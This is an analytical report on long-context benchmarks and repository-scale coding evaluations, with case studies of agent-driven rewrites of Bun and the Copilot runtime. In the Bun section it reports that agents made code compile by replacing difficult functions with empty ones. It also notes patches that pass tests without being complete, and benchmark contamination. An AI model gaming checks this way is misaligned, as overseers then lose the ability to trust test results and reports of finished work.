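| LongCodeEdit | Finding and fixing one bad line in a large body of code |

One model's results can vary widely across these tests. According to the coding site CodingFleet, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 99% at a million tokens with a single needle, 89% with eight separate needles, and 26.3% on eight-needle MRCR, all in the same window. An engineer who relied on the single-needle score would badly overestimate the model's ability to compare training runs.

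### Adding text without making the task harder

When GraphWalks scores fall at greater lengths, the cause could be the longer text or the larger graph. *Context Rot*, which the software company Chroma published in July 2025, avoids this problem by keeping the question and its answer fixed and changing only the amount of text around them. Hong and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several from the Qwen3 family. For each combination of needle (the passage containing the answer) and surrounding text, they used eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. These needle tests took 194,480 calls to the models.

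The surrounding text came from Paul Graham's essays or from research papers. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The researchers wrote eight needles that answered it, some worded much like the question and others much less direct. They measured how close each needle was to the question by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, averaged over five embedding models. For the essay needles, this similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775.

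With short inputs, the stronger models answered well even when the needle shared little with the question, so the needles can't have been too obscure for them. As the input grew, accuracy on the same questions fell, and it fell faster for the less similar needles. Engineers usually face this harder case, because someone who asks why training became unstable is unlikely to use the words in the line of code that caused it.

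The researchers then added distractors, sentences on the same subject that don't answer the question. One gave the best advice from a college professor, and another gave the worst advice from the classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some lowered it much more than others, and these differences widened as the input grew. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often responded that they could find no answer, whereas the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one. An engineer who gets a refusal at least knows to look again. A project's history is full of distractors, such as a default that a later file overrides or the learning rate of an abandoned run.

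The needle's position made no notable difference in this basic test. Earlier research had found that models make less use of material in the middle of a long input, an effect often called "lost in the middle". *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering Under Maximum Effective Context Window Constraints* (Mishra, 2026) still cites that finding as a reason to keep irrelevant files out of the window. Both results can be right, since the models and tasks differed. Position did matter in another of Chroma's experiments, a simple task in which models had to copy a list of up to 10,000 repetitions of a word such as "apple" with one "apples" among them. They placed the different word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. All the models copied less accurately as the list grew, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced unrelated text. Because the output grew along with the input, the errors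 may come partly from the difficulty of writing long outputs.

All 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when they left the essays intact. The researchers don't know why. Source code is highly ordered, so if the same effect applies to it, tests padded with random text overstate how well models would do in a real repository.

The study also tested models on 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The models received the full history in one condition, about 113,000 tokens on average, and only the relevant parts in the other, about 300 tokens. Every model family did clearly better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised both scores but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain two dates that were there.

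Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if customers believe that models handle long inputs badly. But it published its code, so others can check the results, and the experiments are simple enough that a bias in their design would be hard to hide. The models' age is a bigger reason for caution, because all 18 are more than a year old and the study can't show how much their successors have improved.

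### Bugs and call chains in code

Irrelevant code can hurt a model's performance in ways that irrelevant prose does not. Hong and colleagues describe a test called Latent List, in which a model tracks a Python list through a fixed number of operations while the tester adds lines that don't affect the result. Extra print statements hurt performance less than extra operations that cancel each other out. Configuration code often contains similar canceling operations, as when one file changes a setting and a later one changes it back.

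LongCodeEdit, which nrehiew devised in 2025, comes closer to debugging. It starts with working Python functions and makes two small changes to one of them, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to" or a mean into a median. The changed function still runs but fails its tests. The model receives it among many working functions, with the tests for all of them at the end, and has to find and fix it.

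| Longest input with high, stable accuracy | Models |
|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens (the longest tested) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 3 Max |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | Grok 4 |
| Under 32,000 | Kimi K2, GLM 4.5 |

On this task, Grok 4 Fast's usable context was about 2% to 3% of its advertised window of 2 million tokens. These figures are approximate because nrehiew ran only 20 examples at each length. A model that solves 18 of 20 might have a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

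A harder version replaces the tests with more functions, so the model can only check each function against its description. Accuracy on this version was only 60% to 70% with 8,000 tokens. Most failures came from picking the wrong function, and nrehiew suspects that models wrongly identified bugs in correct code. An input of this size takes up less than 1% of a million-token window, so length is very unlikely to be the main obstacle.

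Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, found the same pattern in real repositories. They took tests from 14 Python projects in scientific fields, including machine learning, and hid the value that each test expects. To fill it in, the model had to work out what the code would do, often by following calls through several files. In one condition, the model received up to 10,000 tokens of oracle context, taken from the files that the test was recorded using when it ran. In the other two, a keyword-based search engine chose files to fill 10,000 or 30,000 tokens.

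| Model | Oracle context | Search, 10,000 tokens | Search, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66.6% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 34.1% | 36.7% |

Tripling the amount of retrieved code helped four models and hurt three, though neither effect was large. The extra 20,000 tokens always included irrelevant files and sometimes included one the model needed.

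The oracle column is more relevant to whether context windows are the barrier. With 10,000 tokens of search results, DeepSeek-R1 failed on 41.5% of the questions. Perfect context would have reduced that by 10.6 percentage points, to 30.9%. Some of the remaining failures come from strict grading, which rejected correct values in the wrong format, but wrong values were the most common error for every model.

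In a second task, the model had to list the files a test would use. When shown only relevant files, GPT-4.1 Mini was right about 91% of the files it named, but it found just 36% of those it should have. Models tended to spot the files that a test imports directly and miss those it imports indirectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best F1 score with only relevant files, 66.3%, but its score fell to 46.5% when they made up only a quarter of the 20,000 tokens. Distraction may not explain the whole drop, since the version with irrelevant files could also leave out some of the correct ones.

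None of the seven models is close to the best of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. The comparison between conditions is more likely to still be valid. It suggests that the models had more trouble following the code than finding it at these lengths, which were well below every model's context limit.

Another problem is that much of the text in ML repositories isn't code. Mishra measured ten open-source projects and found that in TensorFlow, a widely used ML framework, 0.5% of the files accounted for 94% of the bytes. The largest files in the projects Mishra inspected were things like training data and stored model weights. Ignoring every file over one megabyte cut the token count by about 80% on average, and in three projects Mishra checked by hand, it removed nothing that developers normally edit. A harness can apply that rule before the model reads anything, which removes much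 of the irrelevant text that lowers models' scores on these tests.

### Scores near a million tokens

Results on MRCR and GraphWalks can be used to track progress across model generations. The MRCR scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI. CodingFleet collected those for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 from developers' reports and outside analyses. The news site Aigazine gives the score for an earlier Claude version and a second score for Opus 4.6. BestHub's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reference site Agentpedia gives GraphWalks results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the restricted-access counterpart of Claude Fable 5.

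| Model | MRCR, eight needles | GraphWalks, breadth-first | GraphWalks, parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Claude version | 18.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% or 78.3% | about 40% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 68.1% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 26.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | – | – |
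| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 45.4% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | – | – |

The figures aren't fully comparable. OpenAI averages its newest MRCR results over inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, which is easier than testing at exactly a million. BestHub describes GPT-5.4's 36.6% both as its accuracy at a million tokens and as an average over 128,000 to 256,000, which would be very different results. According to jc-aiwiki, the Mythos figures are averages of five trials at maximum reasoning effort. These differences aren't enough to explain a rise from 18.5% to 96.3%.

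Progress was uneven, though. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much on MRCR as Opus 4.6. CodingFleet attributes the drop to "calibration reasons", which is vague. It may mean that the newer model declined to answer more often when it wasn't sure which item the question meant. A year earlier, Hong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did worse than older Claude models on long chat histories because they abstained so often. An answer like "I can't tell which poem you mean" reproduces none of the poem and would score close to zero. Still, the model would have had to abstain on a large share of the questions to lose more than 40 points this way.

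A more general reason is that a new model version doesn't improve on the last one in every respect. Developers change the training data and goals, which can unintentionally weaken a skill as specific as repeating the sixth of eight similar poems. In Hong and colleagues' copying test, the old Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat newer Claude models up to the longest output it could write. OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then jumped with Astra.

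The trend also depends on the test. Claude models improved from about 40% to 68.1% and then 79.4% on breadth-first GraphWalks, so those scores alone show no sign of a problem between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the breadth-first task but considerably worse at listing parents. Both tasks use the same kind of input, but each step of a breadth-first search builds on the previous one, while listing parents requires one thorough pass through the text.

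The newest releases put less emphasis on long-context tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with its rivals on 14 benchmarks, none of which is specifically a long-context test. Most measure whole jobs, such as coding, research or using a computer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, accepts the same 1,050,000 tokens as GPT-6 Astra, according to TrustList. For OpenAI's models, then, recent progress has come from using the window better rather than enlarging it.

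### Why 90% is often not good enough

Engineering tasks rarely depend on a single lookup. In the earlier example, five places in a project set the learning-rate schedule, and an agent has to get all five right. If it handles each with 90% accuracy and the errors are independent, its chance of a fully correct result is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For n independent steps at accuracy p, the chance is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
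|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 50-step task from about 0.5% to about 61%, assuming every step must succeed and errors are independent. Late gains on a benchmark can therefore help an agent more than early ones.

The formula underestimates an agent's chance of success when the agent can notice and correct its mistakes. If it corrects 80% of them, 90% accuracy per step becomes 98%, and the chance of getting through five steps rises from 59% to 90%. It will catch far fewer of the silent configuration errors described earlier than errors that cause a crash. The formula also simplifies by treating errors as independent. A model that misreads one override in a project may misread them all, which makes its results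 vary more between projects than the formula predicts.

An agent's accuracy may also fall as its context fills up. If accuracy per step starts at 99% and declines evenly to 90% over 20 steps, the chance of an error-free session is about 32%, compared with 82% if it had stayed at 99%. MRCR and the other tests described here can't measure this decline directly because their questions are about text that somebody else prepared, whereas much of an agent's context consists of its own earlier attempts, some of them mistaken.

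Developers work around these limits by not carrying everything forward. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and uses its own notes to improve its work. Its window holds 1 million tokens, so working at that length depends on notes and context management as well as on how well the model reads. OpenAI introduced a similar experimental feature in Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The model keeps notes when its window fills up, and can search its earlier windows for a requirement or a test result that the notes left out. Astra scores 96.3% near the top of its window, but OpenAI still added the feature because repeated summaries had been losing details such as why a particular fix had failed.

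### Where the gap has closed

A model's usable context can be defined as the longest input at which it scores at least 90%. On eight-needle MRCR, which tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart and repeat the right one, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens but falls below 90% on longer ones. GPT-6 Astra scores 100% in the same range and at least 90% between 512,000 and 1 million tokens. Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's persistent problems. On this task, the gap between advertised and usable context has essentially closed in OpenAI's best models.

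Claude Mythos 5 meets the same standard at a million tokens on the GraphWalks task of listing a node's parents. On the breadth-first task it scores 91.1% at 256,000 tokens and 79.4% at a million, so its usable context by this measure is at least a quarter of its window but less than all of it. Opus 4.8 scored 85.9% at 256,000 tokens. The gap between usable context and the full window is narrowing here too, and part of the remaining gap is due to the larger graph, which would be harder to trace in any format.

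Results are weaker on tests that involve more reasoning. The model platform Opper lists an independent long-context reasoning score of 81% for GPT-6 Astra, well below its MRCR results. Because these are different tests, the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the extra reasoning lowers scores, but it is in the same direction as the differences within GraphWalks and between the two versions of LongCodeEdit.

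The evidence is thinnest for debugging code. LongCodeEdit stops at 128,000 tokens, a limit two models had already reached in 2025, so it can't be used to test whether their successors could find the same bug in a million tokens of code. RepoReasoner's inputs are even shorter, but its results suggest that better use of long windows would solve only part of the problem, since DeepSeek-R1 got nearly a third of the answers wrong when given all the relevant files and nothing else.

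## How coding in whole repositories has improved across model generations

Tests such as MRCR and LongCodeEdit give a model a prepared text and a question about it. In a real project, engineers need an agent to find the code that a change depends on and make the change without breaking anything else. Researchers have measured this ability since 2023. In that time, the best AI systems have gone from fixing one in fifty reported problems to rewriting a program of half a million lines, even though no widely used context window could hold a program that large.

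### SWE-bench in 2023

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the public history of 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the project as it stood before the fix. It must write a patch, which lists the lines to change. The patch succeeds only if the tests for the issue now pass and the project's other tests, typically about 50 of them, still pass.

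In the original experiments, models couldn't search the project or run any code. A keyword search engine chose the files, and each model wrote its patch in one attempt. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or 45 of them. It solved 4.8% with oracle context, meaning the files that the real fix had edited, and 5.9% when it saw only the edited lines in those files and the 15 lines on either side.

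Trouble finding the right files therefore accounts for less than 3 percentage points of Claude 2's failure rate. The model failed 94% of the tasks even when the researchers had pointed it almost to the line that needed changing. Some of those failures may come from missing context, because a fix can depend on files it doesn't edit. But a longer context window alone would have helped very little, because the model was so weak at writing fixes.

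Adding more retrieved files made the results worse. SWE-Llama, in the last column, is an open model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for the task.

| Retrieved text | Average share of the right files included | Claude 2 | SWE-Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 29.6% | 1.96% | 0.70% |
| 27,000 tokens | 44.4% | 1.87% | 0.48% |
| 50,000 tokens | 51.1% | 1.22% | 0.00% |

The largest selection included far more of the files that needed editing, yet Claude 2 solved 28 tasks with it instead of 45. These are small numbers, but all three models tested this way got worse as the text grew.

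The repositories in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, or between 4 and 9 million tokens at 10 to 20 tokens per line. The real fixes change an average of only 33 lines in 1.7 files. SWE-bench therefore tests whether a model can find a few relevant lines in a big project much more than whether it can process the whole project at once.

### Why the original benchmarks wore out

OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. These scores aren't directly comparable with Claude 2's, because the 500 tasks are fairer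 and the later systems were agents that could search the project and run code. The repositories are the same, though, and a window of 1 million tokens holds only about 11% to 23% of an average one, so agents reached 80% without any model being able to read the whole project at once.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave two reasons. The first was that many of the remaining tasks were still unfair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix under any other name fails. That is about 82 flawed problems out of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about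 84%, which left little room for improvement above 80.9%.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about the tasks, and each could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task's text and fix. Claude Opus 4.5 named the exact file and function that a fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code. This undermines SWE-bench in particular, since a model that has memorized where the fix goes doesn't need to search for it.

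OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Its top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Because the top score is well above 70%, some of the broken tasks are evidently too easy to pass rather than impossible, and OpenAI did find tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

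The two benchmarks still show real improvement, because flawed tests and remembered answers can't plausibly explain a rise from 2% to 80%. These problems can explain a gap of a few points between one model and the next, so small differences among the top scores are weak evidence that one model is better.

Later benchmarks require larger code changes. Datacurve, which built DeepSWE, reports that the average solution is 668 lines in DeepSWE and 120 in SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve also audited SWE-Bench Pro and found that its grading accepted 8% of wrong solutions and rejected 25% of correct ones.

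### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A project's maintainers can reject a patch even if it passes every test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the coding company Cognition built with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote criteria for each task and marked some as blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution scores the weighted share of the criteria that it meets.

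The criteria include much more than passing the project's tests. The grading software also runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code doesn't detect the problem. It checks that the patch doesn't change unrelated files. A language model then judges whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. FrontierCode's patches were smaller than DeepSWE's but harder for agents. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 74.1% on DeepSWE 1.1 and 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The number of lines in a change is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for an agent.

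Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) also made the tasks larger. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases that are 25% larger. Version 2.0 also has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. An agent faces the same kind of problem when it has to find all five places that set a learning-rate schedule.

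| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2. A rejected solution counts as zero and no solution can exceed 100%, so at least 49% of the model's attempts cleared every blocker.

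Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost about a fifth or less of their scores on the new version, while Kimi K3 lost 60%. The larger scope may partly explain these drops, but Cognition also raised the standards, so the drops don't isolate the effect of size. Cognition kept the original tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them and for outsiders to check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Cognition also sells one of the models in the table, SWE-2, though SWE-2 did not do well on the new version.

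### Building a program from nothing

An agent that builds a whole program, rather than fixing a bug in an existing one, has to stay consistent with its own earlier decisions, such as what each function is called and which file it belongs in. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and several universities gave agents an empty folder and a written description of a Python library, and asked them to write the complete library. The 104 descriptions averaged 18,800 tokens. They graded the results with the real library's own test suite, which the agents never saw.

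The best agents passed about 40% of the tests on average and rarely got a whole library right. Some stopped before the work was finished. Others lost track of the overall design or wrote files with broken dependencies on each other.

Models with windows of 1 million tokens led the ranking, but their lead may not be due to the longer windows, because they also differ from the other models in developer, size and training. The harnesses differed too. Most models ran in the open-source harness OpenHands, but Gemini 3 Pro kept getting stuck in loops there, so the researchers ran it in Cursor's harness instead.

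Most of the target libraries were also small. The researchers excluded very large projects so that the tasks would fit in current agents' context windows, and 72 of the 104 libraries have no more than about 4,000 lines, or 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. A 128,000-token window could hold any of those 72, although the history of a long session also takes up space. To measure the window's effect, the researchers would have to run the same model in the same harness with its window capped at several lengths.

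Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, sets larger tasks and gives the agent much more to check its work against. The agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a working copy that it can run on any input. The new program has to produce exactly the original's output, including on tests that the agent hasn't seen. The 25 programs include file utilities, programming-language interpreters and bioinformatics tools.

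Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines with more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed only on an unusual case in a rarely used command. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but this is a guess, since nobody has timed people on these tasks.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its release with 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

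The original programs are open source, so the models may have been trained on them. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did seem to have memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the successes.

### The rewrites of Bun and the Copilot runtime

In 2026 engineers used agents to translate far larger programs that people depend on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. One engineer, Sumner, directed the work, which took 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5.

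The code is between 5 and 11 million tokens long, but no single agent had to read it all. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide on how to translate each common pattern. Agents then went through every data structure and recorded in a shared file how long each piece of memory had to last. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448 files. An average file has about 370 lines, so a file and its guidance fit easily into a context window.

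One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner withheld the translator's reasoning from them because an agent that has written code tends to defend it, and in this case the smaller context improved the review.

None of the code worked at first. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and Sumner's software divided them among 64 agents running at once. When the code compiled, the agents worked through the failing tests in the same way. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and changing the instructions when a process went wrong. At one point, agents were making the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones.

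Sumner merged the new version after it passed the whole existing test suite on all six supported platforms, with no tests removed. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates the job would have taken three engineers about a year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so the estimate isn't independent. But Willison looked inside an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found convincing evidence that it runs on the Rust version.

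GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size would have taken too many resources before agents. To keep releasing new versions during the rewrite, GitHub replaced the program piece by piece, using an interface that lets JavaScript and Rust code call each other. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

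| Project | Size | Time | People's part | How they checked it | Cost of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree, in MirrorCode | About 16,000 lines | 14 hours | None during the run | Comparison with the original program's output | $251 |
| Bun | 535,496 lines | 11 days | One engineer directing up to 64 agents | Existing tests with over a million checks, review by other agents, some reading by hand | About $165,000 |
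| Copilot runtime | Over 800,000 lines | About 14.5 weeks | One engineer in most headlines, plus reviewers | Automated tests and human review | About $120,000 |

Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines about the Copilot project credited one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens. The token price excludes the pay of that engineer and of everyone who reviewed the pull requests, which averaged more than 6,000 lines each.

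### Why an existing program makes size easier to handle

An agent that is rebuilding a working program can get an exact answer to almost any question about what the new one should do by running the original. If it forgets how gotree handles an empty file, for example, it can run gotree on an empty file, so it doesn't have to keep that fact in its context window or trust a note.

The existing program also provides a plan. Bun's developers have already divided it into 1,448 files and decided what each one does, so an agent can translate one file without understanding the others. An agent building a new program has to decide how to divide it and then work within that structure.

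The comparison also gives the agent a record of its progress that survives compaction. Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, said on Epoch AI's podcast that agents can keep working far beyond the length of their context window when a task is specified this precisely, because they can tell how much they have finished. A summary of the session may leave out much of what happened, but the list of failing tests is still on disk. Bun's list shrank from 972 test files to 23 in the two days after its first full test run. MirrorCode's current leaderboard allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt, enough to fill a million-token window ten thousand times.

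Most importantly, the comparison exposes mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. The agent can make hundreds of errors and still finish if each one causes a test to fail.

This works only where somebody has written a test. Sumner lists 19 known regressions in Bun, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look alike in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one, the old code checked a result with a statement that also did necessary work. Rust removes that kind of statement from the version users get, so the work still happened only in the version developers test.

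Another regression resembles a failure of memory. An agent set a storage limit to 64 as a placeholder and left a comment in the code saying that a later phase would supply the real value, which could be as high as 2,048. No later agent acted on the comment, and no test failed. The number of file names that Bun could track fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

Few engineering jobs come with a complete reference like this. A new feature has no earlier version to compare it with, and the person who asked for it may not have decided how it should behave. The rewrites therefore show that agents can handle very large codebases when people can check the result automatically, but they are much weaker evidence about work without such checks.

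### Stronger models, longer windows or better harnesses

Between Claude 2 in 2023 and the agents of 2026, developers improved the models, lengthened the context windows and rebuilt the harnesses, so the overall rise in scores can't show how much each change contributed. The Bun rewrite is hard to interpret for the same reason, because Sumner used both a new model and a new Claude Code feature for coordinating many agents. Sumner says the project would have needed a custom harness without that feature.

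Some comparisons change one thing and hold most others fixed.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus instead of Claude 2 | The code shown to the model | SWE-bench, edited lines only | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| Further training of Kimi K3, to make SWE-2 | The base model | FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Further training of Kimi K3, to make SWE-2 | The base model | FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% |
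| The right files instead of search results | Claude 2 | SWE-bench | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 50,000 tokens of search results instead of 13,000 | Claude 2 | SWE-bench | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The evidence that better models matter is good. Claude 3 Opus solved over 50% more tasks than Claude 2 when both saw only the lines around the fix, so neither search nor a longer context window could have helped. Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, an open-weight model already heavily trained for coding, and reported a gain of about 6 points on both versions of FrontierCode. Cognition sells SWE-2, however, and the comparison isolates the effect of training only if both models ran in the same harness. The rise in MirrorCode scores from about 30% to 56% in a year is also mostly due to better models, since Epoch AI supplies the harness, though newer models may also have longer context windows. The Center for AI Safety's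 *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* takes the same approach for the center's public tracker, which tests all models in the same set-up.

Harnesses can matter even more in individual cases. In Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' test, using an index instead of a sub-agent more than doubled Gemini 3 Flash's score, though the other models gained much less. But in *NL2Repo-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest in both OpenHands and Claude Code, so a strong model can do about equally well in two good harnesses. Changes to harnesses also make published scores hard to compare over time. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so part of any rise across that date may be due to the upgrade.

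The two causes also depend on each other. Luo, Mao and colleagues' experiment with notes suggests that a harness that lets a model keep files helps much more once developers have trained the model to use them well.

The evidence for longer windows as a separate cause is the weakest. Claude 2 did worse when given more text, but that experiment is from 2023 and shows only that a model from that time used extra text badly. OctoLong's training on linked code helped with the window fixed at 128,000 tokens, so the gain came from a better model rather than a longer window. No window available to these agents could hold an average SWE-bench repository or Bun, so the agents can't have succeeded on those projects by reading everything at once.

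Longer windows probably helped more modestly, by letting an agent open more files and work longer before compaction. OpenAI gave that reason when it raised the default window in Codex to 500,000 tokens. Codex users can change the window length while keeping the model and harness the same, so Codex would be a convenient place to measure the effect.

A fourth influence is how much people will spend on each attempt. Epoch AI notes that many benchmarks limit each attempt to between $1 and $10, while one MirrorCode attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. An older model might have done better than its published scores suggest if it had run for that long.

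### Whether the code holds up over repeated changes

Almost all of these tests grade a single piece of work. In a real project, the next engineer or agent has to build on the result, and code that works today can make later changes harder.

One FrontierCode task, for example, asks the agent to write one function that prints warnings and to use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line and left the other lines writing directly to the error output. The function printed there too, so a user would see no difference. But if somebody later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file. Lu and colleagues' maintainers considered this a reason to reject the patch.

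Shortcuts like this also increase the context that later work needs. To redirect the warnings, an agent has to read only one function in the maintainers' version, but in Opus 4.8's version it has to find every long warning in the project, and nothing in particular indicates that it should.

An experiment at Anthropic gives some evidence of what happens when agents keep building on their own code. Nicholas Carlini had agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run, and eventually stopped the project. Adamczewski had the impression that progress had stalled and that the agents were introducing new bugs when they tried to make the compiler's output faster. But Adamczewski wasn't sure why Carlini stopped, and he may simply have reached a spending limit of about $20,000.

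Bun's record since its rewrite is better. In the eight weeks between the merge and Sumner's account, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review, and the next release fixes 128 bugs that existed in the last Zig version. Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old. That is partly because it is a close translation, which keeps a design that people worked out over several years. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether agents can maintain the new code.

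A better test would have agents make a long series of changes to one project, each building on their own earlier work, and would compare the quality of the tenth change with that of the first. The daVinci-Agency project came close with its chains of linked pull requests, but it was meant to produce training data, so it discarded the attempts that would have shown how the code deteriorated.

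## Whether the gains reach ML configurations and experiment records

Agents could rewrite half a million lines of Bun because most mistakes made a test fail. Much of the work on an ML project has no such test. An engineer who changes how quickly the learning rate falls can check within seconds that the code runs. But finding out whether the model got better or worse requires training it, perhaps several times, and comparing the result with runs from weeks ago that may have used other settings. Better scores on SWE-bench or FrontierCode are therefore only indirect evidence about this kind of work.

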